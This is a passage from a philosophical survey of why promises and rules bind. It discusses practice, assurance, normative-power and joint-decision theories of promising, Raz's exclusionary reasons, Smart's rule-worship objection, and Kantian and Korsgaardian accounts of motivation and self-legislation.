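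Someone who accepted Rawls's argument would keep his promise out of fairness. He would think that other people had done their part and that it was now his turn. He might agree that the practice deserves support only because it benefits people, but he wouldn't need to expect any benefit from keeping this particular promise.

The usual objection is that this account picks out the wrong victim. If a man promises to drive his neighbor to the hospital and goes fishing instead, Rawls's argument implies that he has taken advantage of everyone who upholds the practice of promising. Van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that all of them should then be entitled to complain, to expect an apology and to forgive him. Other people may well think badly of him, but only the neighbor can forgive him for breaking the promise.

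De Kenessey, in *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, offers practice theorists a way to explain why a broken promise wrongs only the promisee. Millions of people play chess, but someone who cheats wrongs only his opponent, because each pair of players has its own game. If each promisor and promisee likewise have their own two-person practice, a man who goes fishing instead of keeping a promise to his neighbor wrongs only that neighbor.

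That correctly identifies the victim, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from fairness. A stranger who accepts a traveler's promise may have done nothing yet to sustain a practice between them, so the traveler doesn't exploit her efforts if he breaks his promise. She believes him because thousands of other people have kept their promises, and those people aren't part of the practice between the two of them.

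Van Roojen also asks how the practice could have started. Before it existed, nobody could free-ride on it, so the first people who felt bound by their promises must have been mistaken. The duty would then exist because of their mistake, which is odd but not incoherent. Hume at least has an answer, since he thinks people kept promises out of self-interest before they felt any moral duty to.

### Letting someone count on you

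The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that the duty to keep a promise comes from the assurance it gives. A person who promises has deliberately led someone to count on him, and he would wrong her by letting her down. Scanlon's Principle F states the conditions. Put more simply than he puts it, A must do X if:

- A deliberately leads B to expect that he will do X unless she agrees otherwise;
- A knows that B wants to be sure of this, and he acts in order to assure her, with good reason to think he has succeeded;
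- A and B each know all this about the other.

The duty lapses if B consents or if A has a special justification. Scanlon defends the principle by comparing its burdens with its benefits. He thinks people's reasons for wanting assurance they can rely on are stronger than other people's reasons for wanting to be free to disappoint them.

Principle F doesn't mention promises. Scanlon thinks that "I promise to be there at ten o'clock to help you" has the same effect as "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me." Either way, the speaker shows that he knows it would be wrong not to come, which gives the listener another reason to expect him.

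On this account, the victim of a broken promise is easy to identify. She is the person counting on the promisor, and she needn't lose anything else by the breach. Judith Jarvis Thomson's version requires more, because Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor and plan around what he will do.

A promisor who accepted Scanlon's view would be moved by concern for the person he had assured. He could feel this concern even if she would never find out that he broke the promise, so it is different from fearing her anger. But it depends on her counting on him, since otherwise breaking the promise wouldn't let her down.

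### Whether the assurance goes in a circle

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that Scanlon's explanation is circular. Say Ann promises to help Ben with his harvest. Ben might reason that she will come because Principle F requires it, but the principle requires it only if he already expects her to come. So his expectation must come from something other than the principle.

According to Kolodny and Wallace, Ben first expects Ann to come because people have a duty to uphold the practice of promising, and often do. Once he expects her, Scanlon's Principle F applies and gives her a further duty to him. This hybrid account explains why Ben is the victim if Ann stays at home, but it makes Principle F depend on the practice, which Scanlon had hoped to do without.

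Van Roojen replies on Scanlon's behalf that beliefs can support each other without being wishful. He and his companion Jenny were once driving from New Jersey to Nebraska in separate vehicles, before cheap cell phones, and lost each other on the road. They each called van Roojen's parents, about five minutes apart, and the parents passed on messages. Calling made sense for each of them only if the other would call too. Both could see this, and both were right to call.

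He thinks Ann can start a similar process by deciding to help and telling Ben that she will. Because people usually tell the truth about their intentions, Ben has some reason to expect her help. His expectation gives Ann some duty to help under Principle F, which gives Ben more reason to expect her help, and so on.

This process works only if Ben has some reason, apart from Ann's sense of duty, to expect her to come, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Ann's stated intention alone would make Ben 50% confident that she will come, and her sense of duty adds 40 percentage points to the probability if he is certain of her, and proportionately less if he is less certain. His confidence then rises from 50% to 70%, then to 78%, and settles at about 83%, the solution to *p* = 0.5 + 0.4*p*. If her stated intention gave him no confidence, the equation would be *p* = 0.4*p*, whose only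 solution is zero.

So the reply works only if Ben has some reason to believe Ann before she has any duty to him. If they are friends, he usually will, and his wanting help may itself give her a reason to provide it. But Hume's two farmers have very little reason to believe each other's bare statements of intention. People in that position have the most use for promises, and the hybrid account looks stronger in their case.

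### Predictions that don't bind

In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) doubts that promises exist mainly to provide information about what people will do. In one of his examples, a woman would enjoy a party much more if a certain man stayed away, so she asks him to assure her that he will. He says he would love to go, but his doctor says a vaccine will keep him in bed for the next 48 hours. This may reassure her more than any statement of his intentions, which could change.

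If the doctor turns out to be wrong, the man may have to warn her, but he doesn't have to stay at home, as he would if he had promised to stay away. Yet she wanted the same thing in both cases, and the doctor's prediction may have given her better grounds for expecting it. If the duty rested only on her interest in knowing what will happen, it would be hard to see why only the promise binds him.

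People can say, "I've decided to come, and you should plan on it, but I'm not promising." Scanlon treats the last clause as a warning that keeps Principle F from applying. Owens answers that the speaker has encouraged the listener to rely on him and declined only to be bound.

Asking someone for a promise can make them less likely to do what they promise. A man who hates being bound may be happy to give a friend a lift, but if he has to promise, he may resent it and back out when a small difficulty comes up. If the friend knows this and insists on a promise anyway, she gets a stronger claim on him but less assurance that he will drive her.

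### Binding oneself by saying so

Normative-power views accept the appearance that puzzled Hume. A normative power is an ability to change people's rights and duties by communicating the intention to change them. Joseph Raz, David Owens and Seana Shiffrin disagree about why people have this power, but they share the outline of an argument:

1. People have an important interest in being able to bind themselves to one another.
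2. Because of that interest, they have the power to do so.
3. A person uses the power by communicating an intention to bind himself by that very communication, to someone who accepts.
4. He then has a duty to do what he promised unless the promisee releases him.

The speaker's intention to bind himself matters. Owens borrows a case from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal, with a former girlfriend standing in for his fiancée. To everyone watching, he appears to have exchanged vows with her. But Owens thinks he is still free to marry his fiancée the next day, because he never meant to bind himself to anyone else.

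Raz thinks the power to bind oneself is valuable because it gives people more control over their lives. People who close off some options can cooperate and form relationships that depend on trust. Shiffrin thinks people need the power in order to have close relationships on terms of equal respect. Owens instead starts with what the promisee wants, which he calls an authority interest.

If a man promises a colleague a lift home, he gives her the right to decide whether he must drive her. He might later notice that the walk would do her good. If he had only announced an intention to drive her, that might be a good enough reason to change his mind, but because he promised, the decision is hers. Owens claims that people often want this right for its own sake, apart from any wish to know how they will get home.

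Authority in this sense differs from control. A smoker who knows he will probably give in to the next craving can still insist that whether he smokes is up to him. Similarly, the colleague may value having the right to decide even if she suspects the man will forget.

Owens supports this by imagining people more decent than Hume's farmers. These people return favors and give proper weight to each other's interests, so they can coordinate quite well by saying what they intend. If promises only provided information, such people would have little use for them. Yet friends who trust each other do make promises, and Owens thinks the authority interest explains why. The example is suggestive, but even decent people forget things and change their minds, so a friend could want a promise simply to make a plan firmer.

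### Whether saying so is enough

An obvious objection to the second step of the argument is that we can lack a power even if it would be useful. Sailors would benefit greatly from being able to calm storms by declaration, but they can't. We may likewise be unable to create duties by declaration.

A power theorist can reply that people's rights plausibly depend on their interests, whereas storms don't depend on what would be good for sailors. We also accept a similar power elsewhere. When a homeowner says "Come in," she turns what would have been a trespass into a visit, and hardly anyone finds this mysterious. In a 1955 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart suggests that promises seem mysterious only to people who overlook how closely rights are tied to the distribution of freedom of choice. A person who makes a promise gives someone else control over one of his choices.

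The comparison with consent isn't perfect, since the homeowner gives up a claim she already had, while the promisor seems to create a new one. But he also gives up his freedom to do as he likes about the lift. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius compared this to giving away property.

Even if the reply succeeds, it won't satisfy anyone who hoped, like Hume, to explain duties by interests that can be described without mentioning duties. Owens acknowledges that nobody can describe an interest in having the right to impose obligations without using the ideas of a right and an obligation.

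A promisor who accepted a power view would keep his word because the decision was no longer his. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens argues that this alone can make sense of an action. Someone may go on holiday with a friend only because he promised, though he doesn't feel like going and sees nothing else to be said for it. Owens leaves open whether the promise also gives him a reason in the sense of showing that he ought to go. If it doesn't, the promise could motivate him and make the trip intelligible to him without justifying it at all.

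On power views, the promisor therefore doesn't need to think about the interests that justify the power to bind oneself. That power may well be justified by its results, since people's lives would go worse without it. But a man who gave his friend a promised lift in order to preserve a valuable human power would have a rather strange motive.

### A dead friend, a doubtful friend and a lawn

The three views give different answers in cases where nobody seems to lose anything by a breach. The garden promise is one such case.

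Scanlon describes another case, in which a friend who has broken many promises borrows money and promises to repay it. Scanlon doesn't believe him, but accepts the promise to avoid humiliating him. The loan complicates the case, because a borrower owes the money whether or not he promises to repay it. In a simpler version, the friend promises a lift to the station, and the promisee thanks him and quietly books a taxi.

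The third case comes from Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises*. Yuri promises Zora that he will count the blades of grass in his garden, although they both know there is no reason to. If he wrongs her by not counting them, this is a bare wronging, which means that it wrongs her without harming any interest she has apart from the promise.

| | Practice view | Expectation view | Power view |
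|---|---|---|---|
| Garden promise | Binds, because the man used the practice to comfort his friend | Unclear, because nobody is left to disappoint | Binds if the friend's authority outlasts him |
| Lift that nobody expects | Binds, because the rule applies whether or not anyone believes the promise | Doesn't bind | Binds, because the promisee accepted it |
| Counting grass | Binds if the practice covers pointless promises | Binds only if Zora wants the assurance | Binds, according to Owens |

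The expectation view explains the garden case better than people often assume. The friend expected the man to plant the garden, wanted to be sure he would, and died believing it, so the conditions of Principle F were all met at the bedside. Taken literally, the principle then requires the man to plant it unless his friend consents otherwise, which his friend can no longer do.

The reason behind the principle is harder to apply. If the friend's interest was in peace of mind, he had all of it before he died. If he also had an interest in being right about what would happen after his death, the man can still let him down. Van Roojen mentions that Scanlon might add a clause for cases where we know a dead or absent promisee would have released us. If the man is right that his friend would have chosen the clinic, that clause would release him from the promise.

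Power theorists also have trouble explaining how a promise can still bind after the promisee has died. James S. Taylor objects that views like Owens's require a promisee who can exercise authority over the promisor, which the dead cannot do. A power theorist could reply that the promisee made his decision while he was alive and never reversed it. But Owens hesitates over a comparable case, in which a smoker makes the only tobacconist in town promise never to sell him cigarettes again, whatever he says later. When the smoker comes back and begs, Owens finds it hard to say whether selling to him would wrong him, because it is unclear which of his decisions the tobacconist should respect.

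The doubtful friend is a harder case for the expectation view. On that view, if people stop believing him because he keeps breaking his word, he owes them less and less, and eventually he can promise anything without incurring any obligation. Most of us would say he owes an apology whenever he fails to turn up, even if the taxi came on time. Owens can explain why someone might accept such a promise, since the promisee may value the prospect of regret and apology even when he doesn't expect the lift.

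If the friend knew about the taxi and accepted Scanlon's view, Principle F would give him no reason to get out of bed. He could turn up anyway because he had given his word, but then he would be acting on something other than the promisee's expectations.

### Whether a promise needs a point

Riedener and Schwind deny that Yuri has to count the grass. They think a promise can only strengthen a reason that the promisor already communicates in making the promise, and that this must be a reason to do the act for the promisee's sake. They call this reason the promise's point. A promise also protects its point by excluding some competing reasons from consideration.

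This explains why the words of a promise can be a poor guide to what it requires. Someone who promises a friend that she'll be at a pub at eight, so that they can have a drink together, breaks her promise if she arrives on time but leaves a minute later. A man who promised a model ship to a fellow collector needn't hand it over if she has since sold her collection and wants the ship for kindling. And a father who promised his children to stop smoking for the sake of his health can't treat the promise as finished after smoking a few cigarettes at a party. His health still matters, so he should go back to not smoking.

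On their account, a promise multiplies the weight of the reason to do what was promised. Suppose it triples that weight. If the reason to pass on someone's regards weighs 1, promising to do so adds 2. If the reason to look after an imprisoned friend's daughter weighs 100, promising adds 200. This fits the sense that the second promise changes far more than the first, which would be hard to explain if every promise added the same amount. Yuri's reason to count the grass weighs 0, so promising to count it adds nothing.

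Owens could answer that Yuri has given Zora the right to decide, and that she may care about having it even if she doesn't care about grass. Riedener and Schwind allow something close to this. They describe two people who promise each other to exercise three times a week. One of them may get nothing out of the other's good health, but want someone to feel ashamed in front of when she skips a workout. Riedener and Schwind accept that this gives the promise a point. If so, Zora's wish to have some say over Yuri's Saturday might be enough to give his promise a point too.

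It remains disputed whether a promisor owes anything to a promisee who only wants to insist on the promise. If the collector no longer cares about ships and would leave the model to gather dust, Riedener and Schwind think the man can ignore her demand. But they also think people's desires generally give others reasons to act for their sake, and she does seem to want the ship. They would need to explain why her desire doesn't count. The argument against bare wrongings is plausible in the grass example, but it gets weaker the more things its defenders count as a point.

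The garden promise has an obvious point, since the friend cared about his garden. If a dead man's wishes can still give people reasons, the promise strengthens the reason this wish gives. The promise would then lapse if the house's new owner paved over the flower beds, whereas a bare duty to do as one said might still require the man to find somewhere else for the roses. If the promise works by strengthening the existing reason, the man would be moved partly by his friend's love of the garden and partly by having promised, and would have little reason to separate the two.

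### Promising as deciding together

Margaret Gilbert argues that a promise creates a joint decision by two people about what one of them will do. De Kenessey develops a similar theory, in which a promise is a proposal in joint deliberation, the activity of deciding together what to do. For example, two people writing a paper may decide together that one of them will write the introduction. Although only she has to act, she can't drop the plan on her own without wronging her coauthor.

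De Kenessey thinks a promise is a proposal about the speaker's own conduct that takes effect unless the other person objects. Some other proposals, such as a suggestion about where to have lunch, take effect only if the other person agrees. De Kenessey's view would explain why the promisee has to hear the promise and can refuse it, but doesn't have to say yes.

The theory also explains why only the promisee can release the promisor. Someone who has promised his partner to do the dishes tonight will be too ready to find reasons to leave them until tomorrow, so it makes sense that he needs her explicit agreement. She has less reason to let him off too easily, so she can release him just by saying so. A promise to pay a gunman doesn't bind, because the gunman isn't deliberating in good faith. He knows that the victim proposes to pay only because of a threat he shouldn't have made, so the two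 of them haven't decided anything together.

A couple's plan to go for a walk seems less serious than a promise to go. De Kenessey replies that joint decisions vary in firmness, just as individual decisions do. A New Year's resolution, for example, is firmer than a plan to cook spaghetti. If one partner often abandons the couple's plans, the other can ask him to promise, and so get a firmer decision that he can't drop by saying he is busy.

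The doubtful friend also fits the theory, because deciding that someone will do something is different from predicting that he will. If he seems unlikely to do it, a prediction can simply be revised, but a decision commits him to changing what he does. The grass-counting case fits less easily. De Kenessey thinks that people deliberating in good faith should challenge a proposal they know is unjustified. If Zora knows that Yuri has no reason to count the grass, she should object, and if she keeps quiet, it is doubtful that they have really decided anything.

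De Kenessey argues that if joint decisions already do everything promises do, a separate power to promise would be redundant. But he takes it as intuitive that joint decisions bind and doesn't try to explain why. His theory describes the structure of the duty, so Hume could still ask why deciding together binds us, as he did about promising. Hume's challenge might be slightly stronger here, since Bratman denies that even a person's own intentions automatically give him reasons to act.

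The theory is more helpful about motives. A person who has decided something normally stops deliberating and acts on the decision, as Holton thinks the nurse should with her resolution. A promisor who saw his promise as a joint decision would do much the same, except that he couldn't reopen the question alone.

The man with the garden has nobody left to reconsider the decision with. But people often carry out a joint decision after the other person has died. A widow might take the trip she and her husband had planned for the spring, booking the tickets because they had decided to go and perhaps never asking whether she has to.

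## Rules as authorities: excluding other reasons and giving oneself a law

The widow treats the matter as settled when she books the tickets without asking whether she has to. Another widow might ask every morning and conclude each time that the reasons for going outweigh the reasons for staying home. Both take the trip, but only the first treats the decision as authoritative. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of this difference in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975).

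### A soldier under orders

Raz describes a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to seize and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives him weighty reasons to disobey. The soldier admits that his friend may be right, but says it doesn't matter, because it isn't a subordinate's job to decide what is best. He would refuse an order to commit an atrocity, but he thinks this one is ordinary, so he takes the van.

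Raz leaves open whether the soldier should accept the officer's authority, but he claims that the soldier understands what accepting it means. The order gives him a reason to take the van and a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as the inconvenience to the tradesman. Raz calls the second an exclusionary reason. It is a second-order reason because it concerns which reasons to act on, whereas a first-order reason concerns what to do. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that Raz calls the combination a protected reason and thinks that some obligations have this structure. Raz used the idea of exclusionary reasons throughout his work on law and authority, and Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, quotes his description of it as the book's "central new idea concerning practical reason."

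Raz's exclusion applies only to the reasons the soldier acts on, so he can discuss the order with his friend and even come to agree with him. Holton's nurse has to be more careful, because if she reopens the question she will probably act on her answer. Owens is also stricter than Raz, since he thinks a fully conscientious promisor leaves the excluded considerations out of her deliberation.

### Weight and exclusion

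If an order were only a very heavy reason, a great enough inconvenience would justify disobeying it. Suppose the tradesman's inconvenience weighs 5 and the order weighs 8. The soldier should obey, but if the inconvenience weighed 9, he should disobey. We could raise the order's weight to 100, but then a reason of any other kind would also have to weigh more than 100 to justify disobedience.

Now suppose the order weighs only 1 but excludes the tradesman's inconvenience. The inconvenience then doesn't count, whether it weighs 5 or 50, but a reason of weight 2 that the order does not exclude can defeat the order. Unlike a heavy reason, which outweighs any reason lighter than itself, an exclusionary reason removes certain kinds of reason whatever their weight.

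This explains how an obligation can be slight and still be an obligation. In Heuer's example, someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch when an elderly relative urgently needs help. The relative's need may defeat the promise even if the promisor has no obligation to help. But most of us think she shouldn't cancel just because someone has invited her to a better restaurant.

Owens gives a more complicated case. Someone has promised to go on holiday with a friend and then receives a more attractive invitation. Just before leaving, she is injured. The promise excludes the attractions of the other holiday but not the injury. With invented weights of 5 for the promise and 4 for the invitation, the possibilities look like this:

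| Weight of the injury | Promise against injury alone | Promise against injury and invitation | Owens's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 0 | 5 to 4 | She should keep the promise |
| 3 | 5 to 3 | 5 to 7 | Breaking it is justified but wrongs her friend |
| 8 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 12 | The promise no longer binds her |

If the promise were only a reason to be weighed against others, the second and third rows would differ only in how clearly the promisor should break it. On Owens's view, the friend has a complaint in the second row, because the promisor stays away partly for a reason that her promise excluded. Raz is stricter. He holds that people ought not to act on the balance of reasons when excluded reasons tip it, so on his view she should go.

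Raz's other well-known example makes total exclusion look too strong. After an exhausting day, a woman has until midnight to accept an investment. She turns it down without assessing it because she doesn't trust her judgment when she is this tired. But she could discount her judgment and accept only if the investment looked exceptionally good. Her tiredness would then reduce the weight of her other reasons without excluding them.

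### Why anyone should defer

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz says that an authority is normally legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgment. Suppose an investor judges correctly in 70 cases out of 100 and her adviser in 90, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 34 cases, and the adviser will be right in 27 of them. She gets 90 right if she always defers, compared with 70 if she overrules him whenever they disagree.

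To do better than 90, she would have to identify the 7 cases in which only she is right without including too many of the other 27. She can sometimes do this, because some mistakes are obvious. Raz uses the example of adding up thirty numbers to distinguish clear mistakes from great ones. If only one number is a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone repeats the sum. An authority could therefore lose its force when it is clearly mistaken, and people would still not have to check everything it says.

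Raz also uses this account to explain why a directive replaces people's own reasons. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, her decision is supposed to reflect the reasons on each side. If they then weighed her decision alongside those reasons, they would count them twice.

So although the soldier doesn't ask whether obeying will turn out well this time, his obedience is justified because he generally complies better with the reasons that apply to him by obeying than by deciding for himself. Those reasons may include duties to civilians as well as the benefits of winning, so results needn't be all that matters. But Raz still treats this kind of authority as a means, and if the officer's judgment is usually worse than the soldier's, the justification fails. Promises need a different defense, because the promisee usually doesn't know better than the promisor what the promisor should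 do. Raz appeals instead to the value of being able to bind oneself.

### Rule-worship

The soldier's friend might ask why the soldier should follow an order if he can see that disobeying would be better, and Smart asks the same about moral rules. He criticizes the "restricted" utilitarian, who judges acts by rules and rules by their results. Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep a rule when we know that breaking it would prevent misery. He thinks that doing an act because acts of its kind are generally beneficial is no more reasonable than picking a man for the Australian cricket team because all his brothers have played for it.

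Smart concludes that even the rule of the road is only evidence of what other drivers will do. British drivers seem to keep left simply because that is the rule, but in a country of "super-anarchists" who always did the opposite of what they were told, we should keep right.

A defender of rules can reply that people who think they know better are often wrong. Suppose a rule gives the best result in 99% of cases, and a woman who judges each case for herself is wrong 5% of the time. In 10,000 cases there will be 100 real exceptions, and she will recognize 95 of them. But she will also wrongly see an exception in 495 of the other 9,900 cases. When she decides to break the rule, she is right only about 16% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should trust her own judgment over the rule only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time.

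Smart can accept all these figures, because he is asking about a person who has good reason to be completely confident in her calculation. The figures suggest that fewer people are in that position than think they are, but they don't give a person who is in that position a reason to keep the rule.

The effort of deliberating is a similarly limited reason to follow a rule. If checking a case takes 1 unit of effort, a real exception is worth 20 units, and only one case in 100 is an exception, then checking all 100 cases takes 100 units for a gain of 20, so it is better not to check. But once someone has checked, or a friend has done it for him, as in the soldier's case, avoiding that effort is no longer a reason to ignore the answer.

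Rules also help when people can count on each other to follow them. Smart imagines four utilitarians in a country without traffic rules who reach a crossroads at the same time. The best outcome would be for one to go while three wait, but nobody can be sure what the others will do, so they all stop. A rule giving priority to the car from the north would get one of them through at once. The rule would be much less useful if each driver first considered whether her own appointment justified an exception.

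In all three replies, consequences justify following rules, but people are advised not to consider those consequences each time. None of the replies covers a secret exception that someone has identified correctly and with no downside. Frederick Schauer calls this mismatch an asymmetry of authority. An officer may have good reason to want soldiers who never make exceptions, even though a soldier who is certain that his case is an exception has good reason to make one.

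John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), bases a reply on the kind of rule a promise involves. A batter who asks the umpire for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood baseball. A promisor who pleads that breaking his word was best on the whole makes the same mistake about promising, because the point of promising is to give up the freedom to decide on the merits when the time comes. Rawls defended the practice by its benefits, so his reply also rests on consequences, though indirectly. Smart could also say that he understands the practice and is asking whether to follow its rules this time.

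Other replies don't rely on results. In a drought, the authorities forbid people to water their gardens. A man secretly waters a secluded flower bed and sends the flowers anonymously to a home for old ladies. Smart thinks it is far from obvious that he did wrong, although he worries about the strain of keeping the secret. A neighbor who let her own roses die might say that the man took advantage of her restraint, even though he did her no harm. A promisee might similarly complain that the decision was hers to make. Smart would answer that feelings of attachment to rules "smack of superstition" and that we should appeal to benevolence instead. Here the two sides disagree about what can count as a reason, and better estimates of the consequences won't settle that disagreement.

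### Whether a requirement can move anyone

Even if a promise has authority that doesn't depend on results, it still has to get the man to the garden center. David Hume famously called reason "the slave of the passions," and later philosophers developed this into the Humean theory of motivation. Applied to commitments, the argument runs as follows:

1. People act intentionally only if they want something and believe that the act will help to bring it about.
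2. To recognize that a promise requires an act is to have a belief.
3. A belief can't produce a new desire without help from a desire the person already has.
4. So recognizing that a promise requires an act can't, by itself, move anyone to do it.

Humeans often defend the third premise by distinguishing what beliefs and desires are for. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter," the detective should correct his record. But if the man's shopping list says "butter," the mistake is in what he bought. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires are like the shopping list because people try to make the world fit them. It is hard to see how a belief could play the role of a desire.

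Hart's swindler also seems to support the argument, because he could agree that he owes the rent yet feel no inclination to pay. Kantians usually reply that a requirement moves people insofar as they are rational, and that the swindler isn't fully rational. This claim is hard to test unless we can identify irrationality without looking at whether the requirement moved him.

If the Humean argument succeeds, it shows only that a promise cannot move someone without some prior desire. That desire could be to keep his promises for their own sake, just as people want to know the truth about their parents for its own sake. Such a desire is no more a desire for reward than the learned values in the disguised-reward argument are, so the Humean argument supports the anticipated-consequence view less than it might seem to.

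Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), rejects the third premise while more or less accepting the first. He thinks some desires result from recognizing a reason. If the man realizes that he promised and therefore comes to want to plant the garden, his desire is real, but the realization explains it. A Humean will say the man must already have had a standing desire to keep his promises, which the swindler lacks. But if our only evidence for that standing desire is that he responds to his promises, Nagel's description fits the same facts.

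Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who develops Immanuel Kant's ethics, thinks the problem also affects practical reasoning that has nothing to do with morality. Kant thought it was easy to explain why someone who wants to be healthy would follow advice to exercise, because his desire for health supplies the motive. He found moral requirements puzzling because they don't depend on such a desire. In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Korsgaard argues that Kant was wrong about the easy case. Wanting health may cause someone to want to exercise, but it doesn't follow that he ought to exercise. He ought to exercise only if he has made health his end, which he might have done out of duty without wanting it much.

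According to Korsgaard, taking the means to one's ends and acting on a law one gives oneself are both part of what it is to act at all. If she is right, Humeans can't say that people ought to take the means to their ends while objecting to moral requirements on the ground that desire doesn't explain them. They could consistently stop saying "ought" and only describe what people with certain desires tend to do, but then they couldn't say that a man who has decided to get fit and never exercises ought to exercise.

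### Kant on respect

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that people who do their duty feel something, which he calls respect. Unlike fear and inclination, respect comes from a person's recognition that a law binds him. The person doesn't obey in order to have this feeling or to avoid a worse one.

According to the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), people tend to treat their own wishes as laws. When someone compares this tendency with the moral law, he feels humbled, which is unpleasant. But the law comes from his own reason, so he also looks up to it. Kant says that his own spirit bows, whether he likes it or not, before a humble man whose character is more upright than his.

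Kant also imagines a prince who threatens to hang a man unless the man gives false evidence against an honorable person. All the penalties the man faces are for refusing. He might not dare to say what he would do, but Kant thinks he would admit that he could refuse. The example illustrates what Kant means by acting from respect for the law, although the man's belief that he could refuse is weak evidence that he could.

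For Kant, the moral law must do more than give people an inclination to do their duty. Korsgaard illustrates why with a man who would get 4 units of happiness from keeping a promise and 6 from going sailing. If his inclination to keep promises were only one more inclination, he would sensibly go sailing. Kant wants to explain how the law can motivate someone as a command does, however much it frustrates his other desires. This is the motivational counterpart of Raz's distinction, since the thought "I promised" has to do more than add weight to the case for keeping the promise.

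It is still unclear what the feeling of respect contributes. Korsgaard points out that the effects Kant describes occur only in someone who already recognizes morality as a command, and asks why he then calls them an incentive. A Humean might add that a person could lack the capacity for respect. Kant thought no human being lacks moral feeling entirely, so he could agree that respect depends on this capacity and still deny that the man acts to satisfy it.

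### A law to oneself

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to explain the law's authority by what people need in order to act at all. She starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. She thinks other animals can't do this, so their desires simply move them. People who step back need a principle to decide which desires to act on, and Korsgaard regards that principle as expressing who they are.

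Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, prefers a "Constitutional Model," in which reason and passion have different jobs, as the parts of a government do, to Hume's "Combat Model," in which they fight for control and the strongest desire wins. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, illustrates the Constitutional Model with two Canadians who demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. A pundit who does so speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister does, Canada has made a demand, because its constitution gives her that role. On Korsgaard's view, a person likewise acts as a whole only if she has some principle for deciding which desires to act on, without which she is "a mere heap" of impulses.

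Most people have several such principles, which come from what Korsgaard calls their practical identities. These are descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a mother, a psychiatrist or somebody's friend. A psychiatrist doesn't betray her patients' confidences, and if she did, she might say she couldn't live with herself. Korsgaard thinks obligations come from what these identities forbid.

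She borrows a distinction between power and authority from Joseph Butler. People often fail to do what they have decided they should, so reflection doesn't always have power over them. But when they fail, they feel guilt and regret, and so concede that reflection had the right to govern. This gives a personal rule a kind of authority even if the person breaks it. The nurse who drinks before a shift may still think the rule applied to her.

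The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a person who makes her own law can presumably repeal it, as Hobbes said of anyone who tries to bind himself. Korsgaard answers that a law has to cover more than the present moment. She allows people to revise their principles when they meet a case they hadn't foreseen, but the revision has to cover similar cases too. If the nurse repeals her rule only because she wants the wine in front of her, she treats wanting wine as a sufficient reason to drink it, which is incompatible with any rule against drinking. But she replaces the rule with a different one if she repeals it on a quiet afternoon because she has learned that one glass does no harm.

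Critics have also questioned the idea of stepping back. Pendlebury (2025) discusses philosophers who think it makes a person's desires look like alien forces that couldn't be candidates for reasons. Several of them doubt that Korsgaard means this. Unlike a sudden itch, the widow's wish to take the trip she planned with her husband already reflects her view of what is worth doing.

### Unity on bad terms

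Even if Korsgaard is right that people need principles in order to act as one person, it doesn't follow that they need good ones. She says so in *The Sources of Normativity*, where an egoist and someone who follows every passing desire can each have a law of their own. By the same argument, a man might act as one person by making it his principle never to step on the cracks in a pavement.

Cohen gave the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor and keeps his promises, even a promise to kill someone. Korsgaard accepted that he has a real obligation to do what his code requires. But she thought that if he reflected far enough, he would find that he was also obliged to give up the code. She argued that people can value their particular identities only if they value their own humanity, and that they must then value humanity in others.

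In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that bad principles unify people badly. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a defective one, because shelter is part of what a house is for. Likewise, she thinks a bad action is defective because it does less to make its author one agent. Her example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes for a walk to clear his head, enters a bookshop to look for a book, leaves with a friend for a beer before finding it, and gets a headache before the beer arrives. He goes home having achieved nothing, because each desire undercut the last.

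Garnett doubts that Jeremy's principle is to blame for his wasted evening. Jeremy consistently does whatever he most wants at the time. A sensible and virtuous person could have wasted the evening in the same way if the book had been a rare present for his father and the friend someone he loved. A tyrant who pursues power single-mindedly is much better than Jeremy at finishing what he starts, yet Korsgaard considers him even less unified.

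Garnett thinks Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. Korsgaard's argument about the heap shows, at most, that an agent needs some principle by which a part of the agent can speak for the whole. To show that bad principles make people worse agents, Korsgaard needs a stronger kind of unity, and she has to show that agents as such aim at it. Garnett compares her reasoning to arguing that republican constitutions are defective because they separate powers and constitutions are supposed to unify.

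He isn't convinced by the argument for the weaker kind either. He cites Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she should give up her child for adoption but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She sides with her desire to keep this child without adopting any principle about mothers or future children. Her choice seems to express who she is as well as any principle could.

Korsgaard's reply turns to unity over time, using Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects to become conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself because he treats his later reasons as mere obstacles. To be one person over time, he has to treat his reasons as ones that others, including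 his later self, can share. She thinks this leads to the moral law.

Garnett answers that a narrower principle would be enough. If the young man believes that every nobleman should give his estates to his own serfs, he can judge his later self by that standard without accepting that everyone shares the same reasons. A virtuous person who foresees her own moral decline might also have to plot against her later self.

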